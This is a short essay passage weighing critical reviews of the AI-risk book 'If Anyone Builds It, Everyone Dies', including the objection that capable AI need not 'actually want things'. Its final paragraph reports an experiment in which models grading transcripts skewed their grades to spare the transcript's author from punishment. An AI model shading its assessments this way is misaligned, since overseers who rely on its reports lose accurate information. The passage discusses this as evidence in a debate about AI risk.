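In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Kraus (2025) argues that the book's case depends on unsettled questions. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complained that the book was less coherent than its authors' earlier writings, with examples that "don't quite make sense" and premises they hadn't fully explained. She had read a great deal of the older debate, so her complaint can't be put down to unfamiliarity with it. It suggests that the writers, who had been explaining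 the same ideas for over fifteen years, were partly responsible for the misreadings.

Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objects that the authors never show that a capable AI must come to "actually want things". If "actually want" means having felt desires, the objection repeats Searle's mistake. If it means having aims stable enough to guide behaviour in new situations, the objection is a good one, and Goldstein and Levinstein raised it about language models.

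The reviewer seems to have meant the second, judging by the evidence that later gave him or her pause. A note added when the review was reposted describes an Anthropic experiment in which models graded transcripts. The models gave good grades about 74% of the time when they learned that a bad grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, but only 3% of the time when they learned that a good grade would. The models changed their verdicts to spare somebody, and a critic who took "want" to mean a feeling would have had no reason to find that relevant.
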